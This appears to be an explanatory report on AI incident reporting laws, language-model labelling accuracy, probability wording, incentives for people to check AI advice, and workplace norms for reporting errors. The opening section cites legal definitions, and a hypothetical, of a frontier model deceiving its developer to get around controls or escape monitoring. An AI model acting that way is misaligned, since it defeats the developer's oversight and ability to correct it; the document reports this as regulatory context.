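| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a frontier model's weights, or from losing control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
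| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight.

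The same event can be reportable in one place and not in another. If a medical AI recommends the wrong dose and one patient dies, the death fits the EU's definition of a serious incident. It would probably not count in California or New York, since nobody lost control of a frontier model and only one person died. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring but hurts nobody, the two states may require a report, but the EU's definition requires harm. Stealing a frontier model's weights counts in either state only if it leads to death or injury.

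New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and a developer can't postpone it by delaying a formal decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Companies may interpret a definition differently even when two states word it the same way. One developer may think a model's deception "materially increased" the risk, while another considers similar behavior harmless. Each normally judges only its own cases, so nobody can measure their agreement with a statistic such as kappa. California requires developers to explain why an incident qualifies, which will show how they interpret the definition when they report an incident, but not when they decide against reporting one. Regulators could learn more by giving several companies the same invented cases and comparing their answers.

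The reports will also differ in how much they reveal about causes. California's form must cover the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Only the EU reports are likely to support a detailed classification of causes.

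### A language model as a labeller

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied what organisations do after an AI incident. They collected 9,705 incident entries, each with one news article, from three databases. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini extracted the responses in each article, such as an apology or a lawsuit, and gave each record up to five of 32 labels. Two people separately labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels.

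The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two sets share by the number that appear in either. If one person chooses "investigation", "lawsuit" and "refund", and another chooses "investigation", "lawsuit" and "new safety rules", they share two labels out of four, so the index is 0.5. The table shows the index for all 300 records together.

| Pair | Jaccard index | Identical labels | Kappa |
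|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.66 | 27% | 0.76 |
| Model and first person | 0.76 | 48% | 0.84 |
| Model and second person | 0.81 | 55% | 0.88 |

The model agreed with each person more than they agreed with each other. This doesn't show that it was the best labeller of the three, because a model can produce this pattern just by being more consistent. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a usual reading, and two people each follow it 80% of the time and depart from it independently. They agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always follows the usual reading agrees with each of them 80% of the time. These percentages would be the same if the usual reading were wrong, but the model would then be wrong every time.

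The model and the people worked only from the category names, although the researchers had written detailed rules for borderline cases. The test therefore shows that the model and the people interpret the names similarly, not that they apply the scheme as written. One of the rules also puts a government fine in the legal category only, while a worked example labels a $10 million fine as both legal and financial. Another round of labelling, this time with the rules, might have exposed this contradiction.

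The people also saw the model's list of responses rather than the original articles, so they could easily repeat its mistakes. One record concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. The record received a label for restricting an AI system because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended its news summary tool, a different product. Anyone who saw only "Apple suspended its tool" would probably have chosen the same label. In a separate check of 100 articles, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the source.

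Popchanovska and colleagues argue that the labels are good enough for totals over thousands of records. Random errors cancel out in large totals, but errors that the model makes every time do not. To find these, someone would have to label a sample of the original articles using the full definitions and compare those labels with the model's.

### Words for uncertainty

Words such as "likely" are categories too, and people read them very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65%. He asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

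US intelligence agencies now use fixed ranges, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Organisations use the same words for different ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55–75% in British intelligence reports, but at least 66% in those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the official meanings. Printing the numbers beside the words helped people read the terms as intended.

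Language models learned these words from text by people who use them in all these ways. Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked people and ten models to turn such words into numbers (*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, 2024). Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's. But when a sentence reported how sure somebody else was, whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers more than people's. These models are now old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

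A team that pools forecasts can avoid most misunderstandings of words like "likely" by asking everyone, including the AI, for a number. If a forecaster correctly puts an event's probability at 60% and calls it "likely", but the program records 80%, the expected Brier loss rises by 0.2², or 0.04.

### Disagreement as error or information

The Microsoft team aimed to remove disagreements and used only the agreed labels in its analysis. This makes sense when each case has a right answer that a better rule or more evidence would reveal. It also suits legal duties, since a company must either report an incident or not.

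Some researchers think that storing only the majority label throws away useful information. If six people out of ten call a comment hateful, storing only "hateful" makes it look the same as a comment on which all ten agreed. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement can show which cases are ambiguous and which categories are badly drawn. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is just carelessness. They asked people whether one sentence followed from another, and found that disagreement often persisted as they collected more answers and varied how much context people saw.

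The working cycle offers a practical way to tell these cases apart. If a clearer rule makes the disagreement disappear on new cases, it was probably error. If people who understand the rule still disagree, the designer should keep the split, even if someone has to make a final decision. (A strict enough rule can also force agreement on an arbitrary answer, as "use the first cause mentioned" might.)

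Kumar and colleagues recorded such doubts in their registry by flagging 113 records in which it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had acted, so they could check how much these records affected the results. Among records where they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved realised harm. Leaving out the debatable records gave 32%, and reclassifying them to make the figure as low or as high as possible gave 27% and 42%. Readers could not calculate these alternative figures from the final labels alone.

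Replacing several people with one language model hides their disagreements. In Popchanovska and colleagues' test, the two people chose different sets of labels for 73% of the records, but a single set of labels from the model doesn't show which ones. Running the same model again may reveal some of its uncertainty, but it won't show where people with different experience or values would disagree.

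### When new cases do not fit

A growing "other" category is an obvious sign that a scheme needs revision. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 113 of the 487 records have a trigger that fits none of the seven named types. A small "other" category does not show that the scheme fits, because labellers may force cases into the nearest alternative. GPT-5-mini gave "other" alone to only 67 of the 6,893 records it labelled. However, it labelled one record "denial" because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you," although the extracted responses had nothing to do with fixing an AI system.

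Popchanovska and colleagues had themselves revised an older scheme from MIT, which sorted 831 recommended safety measures into 23 subcategories. The MIT scheme covered what organisations plan to do to reduce risk, so it had no separate place for lawsuits, regulators' fines or companies that deny responsibility. GPT-5-mini read the responses in batches and drafted new categories for each batch. The researchers grouped the drafts that did not match MIT's scheme into nine new subcategories, which received 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. That share overstates how badly the old scheme fitted, because a fifth to a third of those labels were for investigations, which overlap with the old scheme's subcategories for testing and incident response.

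GPT-5-mini contributed substantially to finding new categories by suggesting what the old scheme lacked, despite Mulgan's doubts about AI's role in this task. But people chose among the suggestions, drew the boundaries and decided that a list of responses should include denial. Mulgan's view is better supported for that last kind of decision, which depends on the classification's purpose.

Every revision of a classification makes it harder to compare new figures with old ones. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that without revision, a scheme based on the AI methods of the early 2010s would now put most incidents under "other". A designer can make figures easier to compare across a revision by keeping the original reports and relabelling a sample of old cases under the new rules. Suppose a category rises from 10% of incidents to 15% in the year the scheme changes. If relabelling puts 14%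 of the previous year's incidents in that category, most of the rise came from the change of scheme. Language models make relabelling easy, but changing the model can also shift the figures, so the same model should label the old and new cases.

Laws are slower to revise. From 2028, New York's new AI office must publish an annual report that includes any recommended changes to the law. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. California also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10²⁶ threshold. If many of those incidents turn out to be serious, that would be a good reason to lower the threshold.

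## Incentives for checking AI advice

Agreed categories let an organisation compare answers from people and AI, but they don't make anyone think hard about a case. Once an AI has suggested an answer, a person can accept it in a second or spend several minutes working through the case. If the pay is about the same, accepting may be the sensible choice even for someone who is better at the task than the AI. Scoring rules can reward people for honestly reporting their own judgement, but people have to think about the case first to form one.

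### When accepting the AI's answer pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a simple model. A person earns a reward γ if the final answer is right and loses a penalty β if it is wrong. They can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability A, or solve the case themselves, which costs effort worth λ and gives the right answer with probability H. Accepting has an expected value of Aγ − (1 − A)β, and solving has an expected value of Hγ − (1 − H)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

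A ≥ H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose the reward for a right answer is 6p, the penalty for a wrong one is 4p, and the effort of solving the problem oneself is equivalent to losing 1p. Someone who is right 80% of the time will accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right 72% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 3.2p on average and solving the problem is worth 3.0p. The person over-relies on the AI because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to them, even though they have judged both accuracies correctly.

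Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. The bonus cancels the cost of effort, λ, when Hθ = λ, where H is the person's chance of being right. In this example H is 80% and λ is 1p, so the bonus is 1.25p. Solving the case is then worth 4.0p, and accepting the AI's advice is still worth 3.2p.

Whether an employer should pay this bonus depends on how much a wrong answer costs it. Solving the case raises the chance of a right answer by eight percentage points. If only 10p is at stake, that gain is worth 0.8p, less than the 1p cost of the effort, so nobody loses by accepting the AI's answer. The effort is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth at least 12.5p more than a wrong one. In many jobs the difference is far larger, but little of it falls on the worker.

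In many experiments, participants have no money at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI, and more than a third of the studies described a basic payment but no bonus. As γ + β approaches zero, the model predicts that people will accept almost anything the AI suggests. Many people do try without a bonus, but some of the over-reliance in such studies may come from how researchers pay participants.

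### Testing the bonus

Holstein and colleagues tested their idea on 180 online participants in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to a second screen to choose a category themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs that people classify better than the AI does, ten that the AI classifies better, and ten that both classify about equally well.

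One group earned a bonus for each of its own correct answers, and another earned a larger bonus only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. All three groups could earn at most £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it oneself | none | 3p | 6p if the AI was unsure |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
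| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer. But the bonus depended on pressing the "solve" button, and people could press it and then enter the AI's answer from memory. Some answers that matched the AI's reflected honest agreement, as they must have in the group that was offered no bonus. However, several participants said they had chosen to solve photographs on which they already agreed with the AI, just to get the money.

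The photographs that the AI classified correctly, but people working alone often didn't, provide further evidence of copying. With the fixed bonus, participants accepted the AI's answer on 30% of these photographs but got 84% right, so they must have been right on roughly 77% of those they chose to solve. The same calculation gives about 30% for the group without a bonus. A 3p bonus is unlikely to have made people that much better at recognising blurred photographs.

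The fixed-bonus group also worked faster than the researchers expected. The researchers had set the payments assuming that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds, so that someone who solved every one would finish 15. The group finished 27 on average while solving most of them.

The model leaves out copying, which takes almost no effort and earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. In the earlier example, copying an AI that is right 72% of the time would be worth 0.72 × 7.25p − 0.28 × 4p, or 4.1p, while real work is worth 4.0p. The bonus meant to remove the distortion therefore leaves the person slightly better off copying. An employer could prevent this by hiding the AI's answer until the person has given their own.

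### Did accuracy improve?

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, and Holstein and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.0 for this difference. (Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as statistically significant.) For two groups of n people each, t is roughly

d × √(n/2),

where d is an effect size, calculated in nearly the same way as Hedges' g. Here d was 0.087, so with 60 people in each group t should be about 0.5. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this big more often than not. To reach 5.0, each group would have needed about 6,700 people.

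The likely cause is how the analysis weighted participants. Holstein and colleagues reasonably gave more weight to people whose results they could estimate more precisely. Their formula gives a typical participant a weight of about 110, so the weights of 60 participants add up to about 6,600. The analysis seems to have treated that total as the number of people.

The same correction reduces the t statistics for acceptance from 133 and 97 to about 9 and 7, which is still very strong evidence that the bonuses changed whether people accepted the AI's answer. But the evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weak.

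The weights also affected the averages, because people who always or never accepted the AI's answer got the largest weights. The 13.0% acceptance rate with the fixed bonus is lower than that group's rate on any of the three kinds of photograph (18%, 30% and 15%). An ordinary average could not be lower than all three. A simple average over the three kinds gives acceptance rates of 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus, and accuracies of 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1% respectively.

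The targeted bonus may therefore have helped by more than one point. A good incentive should help on the photographs that people judge better than the AI does, and accuracy on those rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. But the t-statistic for this gain should be only about 1.4, so the experiment was too small to show whether the gain was real. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported more mental strain. On either set of averages, they gave no more correct answers in their five minutes than people without a bonus.

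### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check AI advice only when checking is worth it to them, they should check less as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could score their choices because the applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some had no AI, while others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time and were told its accuracy.

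| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were one point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a scale that also counted their confidence, the gap was larger and borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The difference in time was much clearer, although recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more sections of each application.

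Recruiters with the better AI, whom Dell'Acqua describes as falling asleep at the wheel, spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. It may therefore be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. More experienced recruiters accounted for much of this effect. The measured accuracy of recruiters with the better AI was two points higher than that of recruiters with none, although Ethan Mollick goes further than Dell'Acqua and writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions.

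Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic criticism that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters. Based on the figures in the table, recruiters overrode it correctly on about 8% of applications and wrongly on about 18%. A bonus for independent judgement would probably have made their results worse. When recruiters overrode the 75% AI, they were right about half the time, so their changes made almost no difference overall.

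Collins also notes that recruiters read that the better system had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so the wording may have influenced them as much as the percentages did. He expects the effect on time to hold up better in a new experiment than the effect on accuracy, which seems right given the p-values.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were freelancers doing a one-hour job, and there is less evidence from people's regular work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters at the job site Jobindex, who add their own searches to the AI's recommendations and make the final decision about which candidates to contact. But it examined gender bias, so it can't show whether recruiters work less carefully when the recommendations improve.

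### Paying people to catch rare errors

Suppose checking a case takes effort that a worker values at 10p, and catches every error the AI makes. The employer pays only for correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the worker's chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least £1 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the payment has to be at least £10, and at 0.1% it has to be at least £100. The employer pays this on nearly every case, because nearly every answer is correct.

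Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025. Suppose an error costs the employer £50 and the AI makes one in every 100 cases. Checking a case saves 50p on average and takes 10p worth of effort, but the employer has to pay £10 to get it checked. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that managers may sensibly respond by delaying the use of AI, letting it work alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

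Changing the payment formula can't fully solve this. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the required payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. This holds for any rule that depends only on whether workers' answers are correct, including random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other workers. The minimum they prove for the most general rules grows more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p) for workers who are indifferent to risk. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, this minimum triples, while simple payments per correct answer have to rise a hundredfold.

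Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant wrong AI answers in a small share of cases and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a £2 bonus makes checking worth 10p per case on average. This average stays the same however accurate the AI becomes, because the employer controls how often planted errors appear.

The employer can plant errors by altering correct AI answers or by reusing old cases in which somebody caught a real mistake. Altered answers are easy to produce, but workers may learn to recognise them. Old mistakes are more realistic, but there are few to reuse if the AI is very accurate. Planting errors also doesn't show whether checking is worth its cost. If each error costs £50, errors occur in 0.1% of cases, and checking a case takes 10p of effort, then checking costs more than the 5p per case it saves.

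The growing payments also depend on the assumption that an employer can't fine workers. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a £10 fine for every missed error would give a worker a reason to check each case for a wage of little more than 10p. But the fine has to rise as errors become rarer, as the payment did. Few people would accept a fine of £100 on a job worth pennies, especially if even careful checking sometimes misses an error.

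### Work that nobody measures

A worker who checks AI answers usually has other duties, such as clearing a queue, keeping up their own skills or reporting odd patterns to a colleague. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how rewarding one duty can worsen performance of the others.

In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between clearing cases, which the employer can count, and checking them carefully, which the employer can't see. How burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. If each unit of effort spent clearing cases earns 10p and each unit spent checking earns nothing, the worker gains 10p for every unit moved from checking to clearing, until no checking is left. The worker will do both only if an extra unit of effort earns the same on each, so if checking can't earn anything, clearing cases must not earn a bonus either.

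A flat salary can therefore be better than a bonus for the easily counted part of the job, if people will do a reasonable amount of work for a salary. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the work into two jobs, one with the measurable duties and one with the rest. For example, one person might clear routine cases for a bonus while a colleague on a salary checks the difficult ones.

Planted errors let an employer measure checking, but only for the kinds of error the employer thinks to plant. If the planted errors are all wrong dates, workers have a reason to look for wrong dates and ignore misleading conclusions. The fixed bonus in the photograph experiment had a similar fault, because Holstein and colleagues wanted independent thought but could observe only which button people pressed and whether the answer was right.

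### Blame for following or overriding the AI

The penalty in the effort model can also be a reprimand, a lawsuit or a lost contract, and it may depend on whether the person followed the AI. Suppose a right answer earns 6p and the person doesn't mind the effort of checking. If a wrong answer costs 4p after following the AI but 12p after overriding it, someone who is right 80% of the time on their own will accept any AI that is right at least 64% of the time. If the penalties are swapped, the AI must be right at least 89% of the time before the same person will accept it. Unequal blame can therefore cause over-reliance or under-reliance on AI, even when people don't mind the effort of checking.

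Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding an AI can increase a doctor's risk of being held liable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge cases in which a doctor received advice from an AI and the patient was later harmed. When the AI advised standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were judged more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI advised unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not judged more favourably than those who accepted it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. The cases were invented, and real courts also hear expert witnesses, but a doctor worried about being sued could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the AI is safer.

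An employer's scrutiny can instead make people rely less on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted images with an AI's recommendations. They accepted about 14% fewer recommendations when the human resources specialist evaluating them could see how much they relied on the AI. Depending on the job, a worker could therefore underuse AI to impress a manager or overuse it to avoid a lawsuit.

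Older experiments found that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. People who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid. In earlier research with professional pilots, telling them they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who felt responsible for their performance checked the automation more often. This second result is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. The aids were also much simpler than current AI.

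Taking away someone's authority can also weaken their motivation. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey discusses a company that lets an AI overrule a manager to prevent biased hiring. The manager may then stop making an effort, because their judgement no longer decides who is hired.

### How much of the loss the worker bears

A worker and an organisation can disagree about checking even if nobody assigns blame unfairly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to hand tasks to an AI and how carefully to check the results. In the paper's example, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the organisation, and failure is worth −6 and −12. The organisation also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, for instance through higher pay. The worker alone succeeds 75%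 of the time, and the AI 65%.

The table applies these figures to a worker for whom doing the task by hand costs 3.

| What the worker does | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task by hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Uses the AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses the AI and checks well | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

A worker who is good at finding the AI's errors will choose to check, and both the worker and the organisation gain. For workers who are poor enough at finding errors, checking is not worth the effort, so their best choice is to use the AI without checking. Compared with working by hand, the worker then gains 1.6 and the organisation loses 1.7.

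In the model, a worker who gains anything by handing one task to the AI also gains by handing over every similar task. A slight improvement in the AI, or a slight difference in checking ability, can therefore move someone from doing everything by hand to handing everything over. A manager watching for a gradual decline in effort might see no warning.

Making the worker bear more of the loss from failure can help, but the increase may have to be large. The poor checker goes back to working by hand only if the worker's loss rises from 6 to more than 22, nearly twice the organisation's own loss. The threshold is this high because the worker bears all of the effort, while the organisation counts only 30% of it. Training the worker to find errors, or paying for the time it takes, may be cheaper than such a severe penalty. Huang and colleagues also show that, over some ranges, stronger incentives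 or a better AI can make the organisation worse off.

### When a whole group stops checking

Colleagues often rely on each other's work, so one person's decision to skip a check affects the others. Suppose two analysts use each other's reports. Checking a report takes its author two hours and saves each analyst 1.5 hours of later work. If both check their reports, each spends two hours and saves three, gaining one hour. If only one checks, that analyst loses half an hour and the other gains 1.5 hours. If neither checks, neither gains anything.

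Each analyst is half an hour better off skipping the check, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it, although both would be better off if they both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that AI use creates such dilemmas on a large scale. In a big organisation, each person's checks barely affect the quality of what they receive from others, so people are more tempted to skip checking.

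Hila also explains how a group could get stuck. The value of delegating to AI for each person, when n people do it, is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the benefit of working the same way as each additional person. Hila expects P to fall once many people delegate, because unnoticed errors spread and people get worse at finding them.

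Suppose delegating takes one unit of effort, r is 0.05, and quality falls from 0.90 when one person delegates to 0.60 when ten do. The value to each person still rises, from 0.95 to 1.10. Checking takes two units of effort and gives a quality of 0.95, so if one of the ten goes back to it, that person gets 0.95/2 + 0.05, or about 0.53. Nobody has an incentive to change first, even though quality has fallen by a third. Much of the loss may fall on customers or readers, whose interests the formula leaves out.

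People may also copy their colleagues. Hila thinks that seeing others delegate to AI tends to spread the habit, while openly discussing what use is acceptable can create obligations to check. A minority who care about accuracy or want to understand their work may keep checking anyway, which would stop the whole group from giving up checking.

An organisation can encourage checking with audits, penalties or a requirement to record where information came from. In the two-analyst example, skipping a check saves half an hour. If an audit detects one skipped check in ten, a penalty worth more than five hours of work removes the advantage of skipping. Hila's argument is theoretical, with no data on how quickly groups stop checking or whether audits make them start again. To find out, an organisation could introduce audits in some teams before others and count how many planted errors each team catches.

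## Workplace norms on errors, AI use and responsibility

Audits and bonuses depend on what an employer can observe, but some things stay hidden unless somebody mentions them, such as a doubt about a colleague's figures or the fact that a chatbot wrote half a report. The part of workplace culture that matters most here is therefore what people expect to happen if they object, admit an error or disclose how they did their work. These expectations can be very different in two teams on identical contracts.

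Doubts that are probably wrong can still be well worth hearing, but they are the easiest to suppress. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI-drafted forecast contains a mistake that would cost the company £10,000. Mentioning this doubt is worth £2,000 to the company on average, but the analyst has an 80% chance of raising a false alarm in front of colleagues. If colleagues ridicule false alarms and give only brief thanks for correct ones, the analyst will probably keep quiet.

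### Why better teams can report more errors

Researchers usually study these expectations as psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, the Harvard management researcher Amy Edmondson (1999) defined it as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as asking for help, disagreeing or admitting a mistake. The idea grew partly out of a surprising result in an earlier hospital study.

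Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises that study, which Edmondson published in 1996. Trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff. The better-led units had more errors, although she had expected them to have fewer. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain this.

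Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she describes open units where managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a stricter unit, a nurse who had made an error felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

A recorded error rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that come to light. If one unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and 60% come to light, its recorded rate is 12. If another makes 30 and only 10% come to light, its recorded rate is 3. The second unit looks four times safer, although it makes 50% more errors.

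Other evidence from the hospitals fits this explanation. A researcher who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with the rate of errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with the rate of those that investigators also found in the charts. With only eight units, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The study also can't show whether the open units actually made fewer mistakes.

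An organisation that checks AI output can partly avoid this problem by planting errors and measuring what share of them each team reports, which a hospital could not do with drugs.

### Measuring psychological safety

In the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and she averaged the ratings within each team. Members of the same team gave fairly similar answers, which suggests that the scores reflect differences between teams and not just individual temperaments.

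Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with members' own ratings of how much their team sought feedback, discussed errors and tried to improve. When managers outside the team rated the same behaviour, the correlation was 0.60. The 0.60 figure is the better guide, because people who like their team may give it high marks for everything. Psychological safety correlated at 0.47 with outsiders' ratings of the team's performance.

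Structure and resources explained only part of the differences. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes a publications team that scored 3.9 out of 7, while two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the low-scoring team said its leader did not want to know when things went badly.

This was one survey at one company, so good performance may also have made teams feel safe. Edmondson acknowledged that her questions could not fully separate psychological safety from trust. She expected psychological safety to matter less in tightly specified work, such as a machine-paced assembly line, than in work where people must work out what a good result looks like.

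### Aviation's promise to people who report

A good team leader can encourage people to admit mistakes, but staff may also want to know in writing what will happen to them if they do. In a well-known aviation case from December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and 92 people died. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

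Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report such near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish the people who report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database, and sends the reporter a dated receipt.

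If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, that receipt can spare the pilot a fine or suspension. There are several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly.

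The FAA can still put the violation on record. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The promise binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the mistake another way can discipline the pilot unless it has made its own promise.

A company could offer similar terms to employees who send out AI output and then find a mistake in it. It would not discipline anyone who reported the mistake promptly, but would not protect anyone who deliberately hid it. Managers could sort the reports into agreed incident categories, but shouldn't treat the number of reports as an error rate, for the same reason as in the hospitals.

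### Warnings that nobody acted on

People also need reason to think that a report will change something. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups.) Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure. NASA and its contractor launched anyway. They had become used to accepting faults that had not yet caused a disaster, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". An office could come to accept skipped checks on AI output in the same way if staff skip them for a year and nothing obvious goes wrong.

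An organization can also respond to bad news by changing how it measures a risk instead of changing its decision. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that the bank's bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, and it responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

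Some organisations appoint an official critic to make sure somebody objects. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or others saw it as a formality. An AI system told to argue the other side may have little effect for the same reasons. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics need information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

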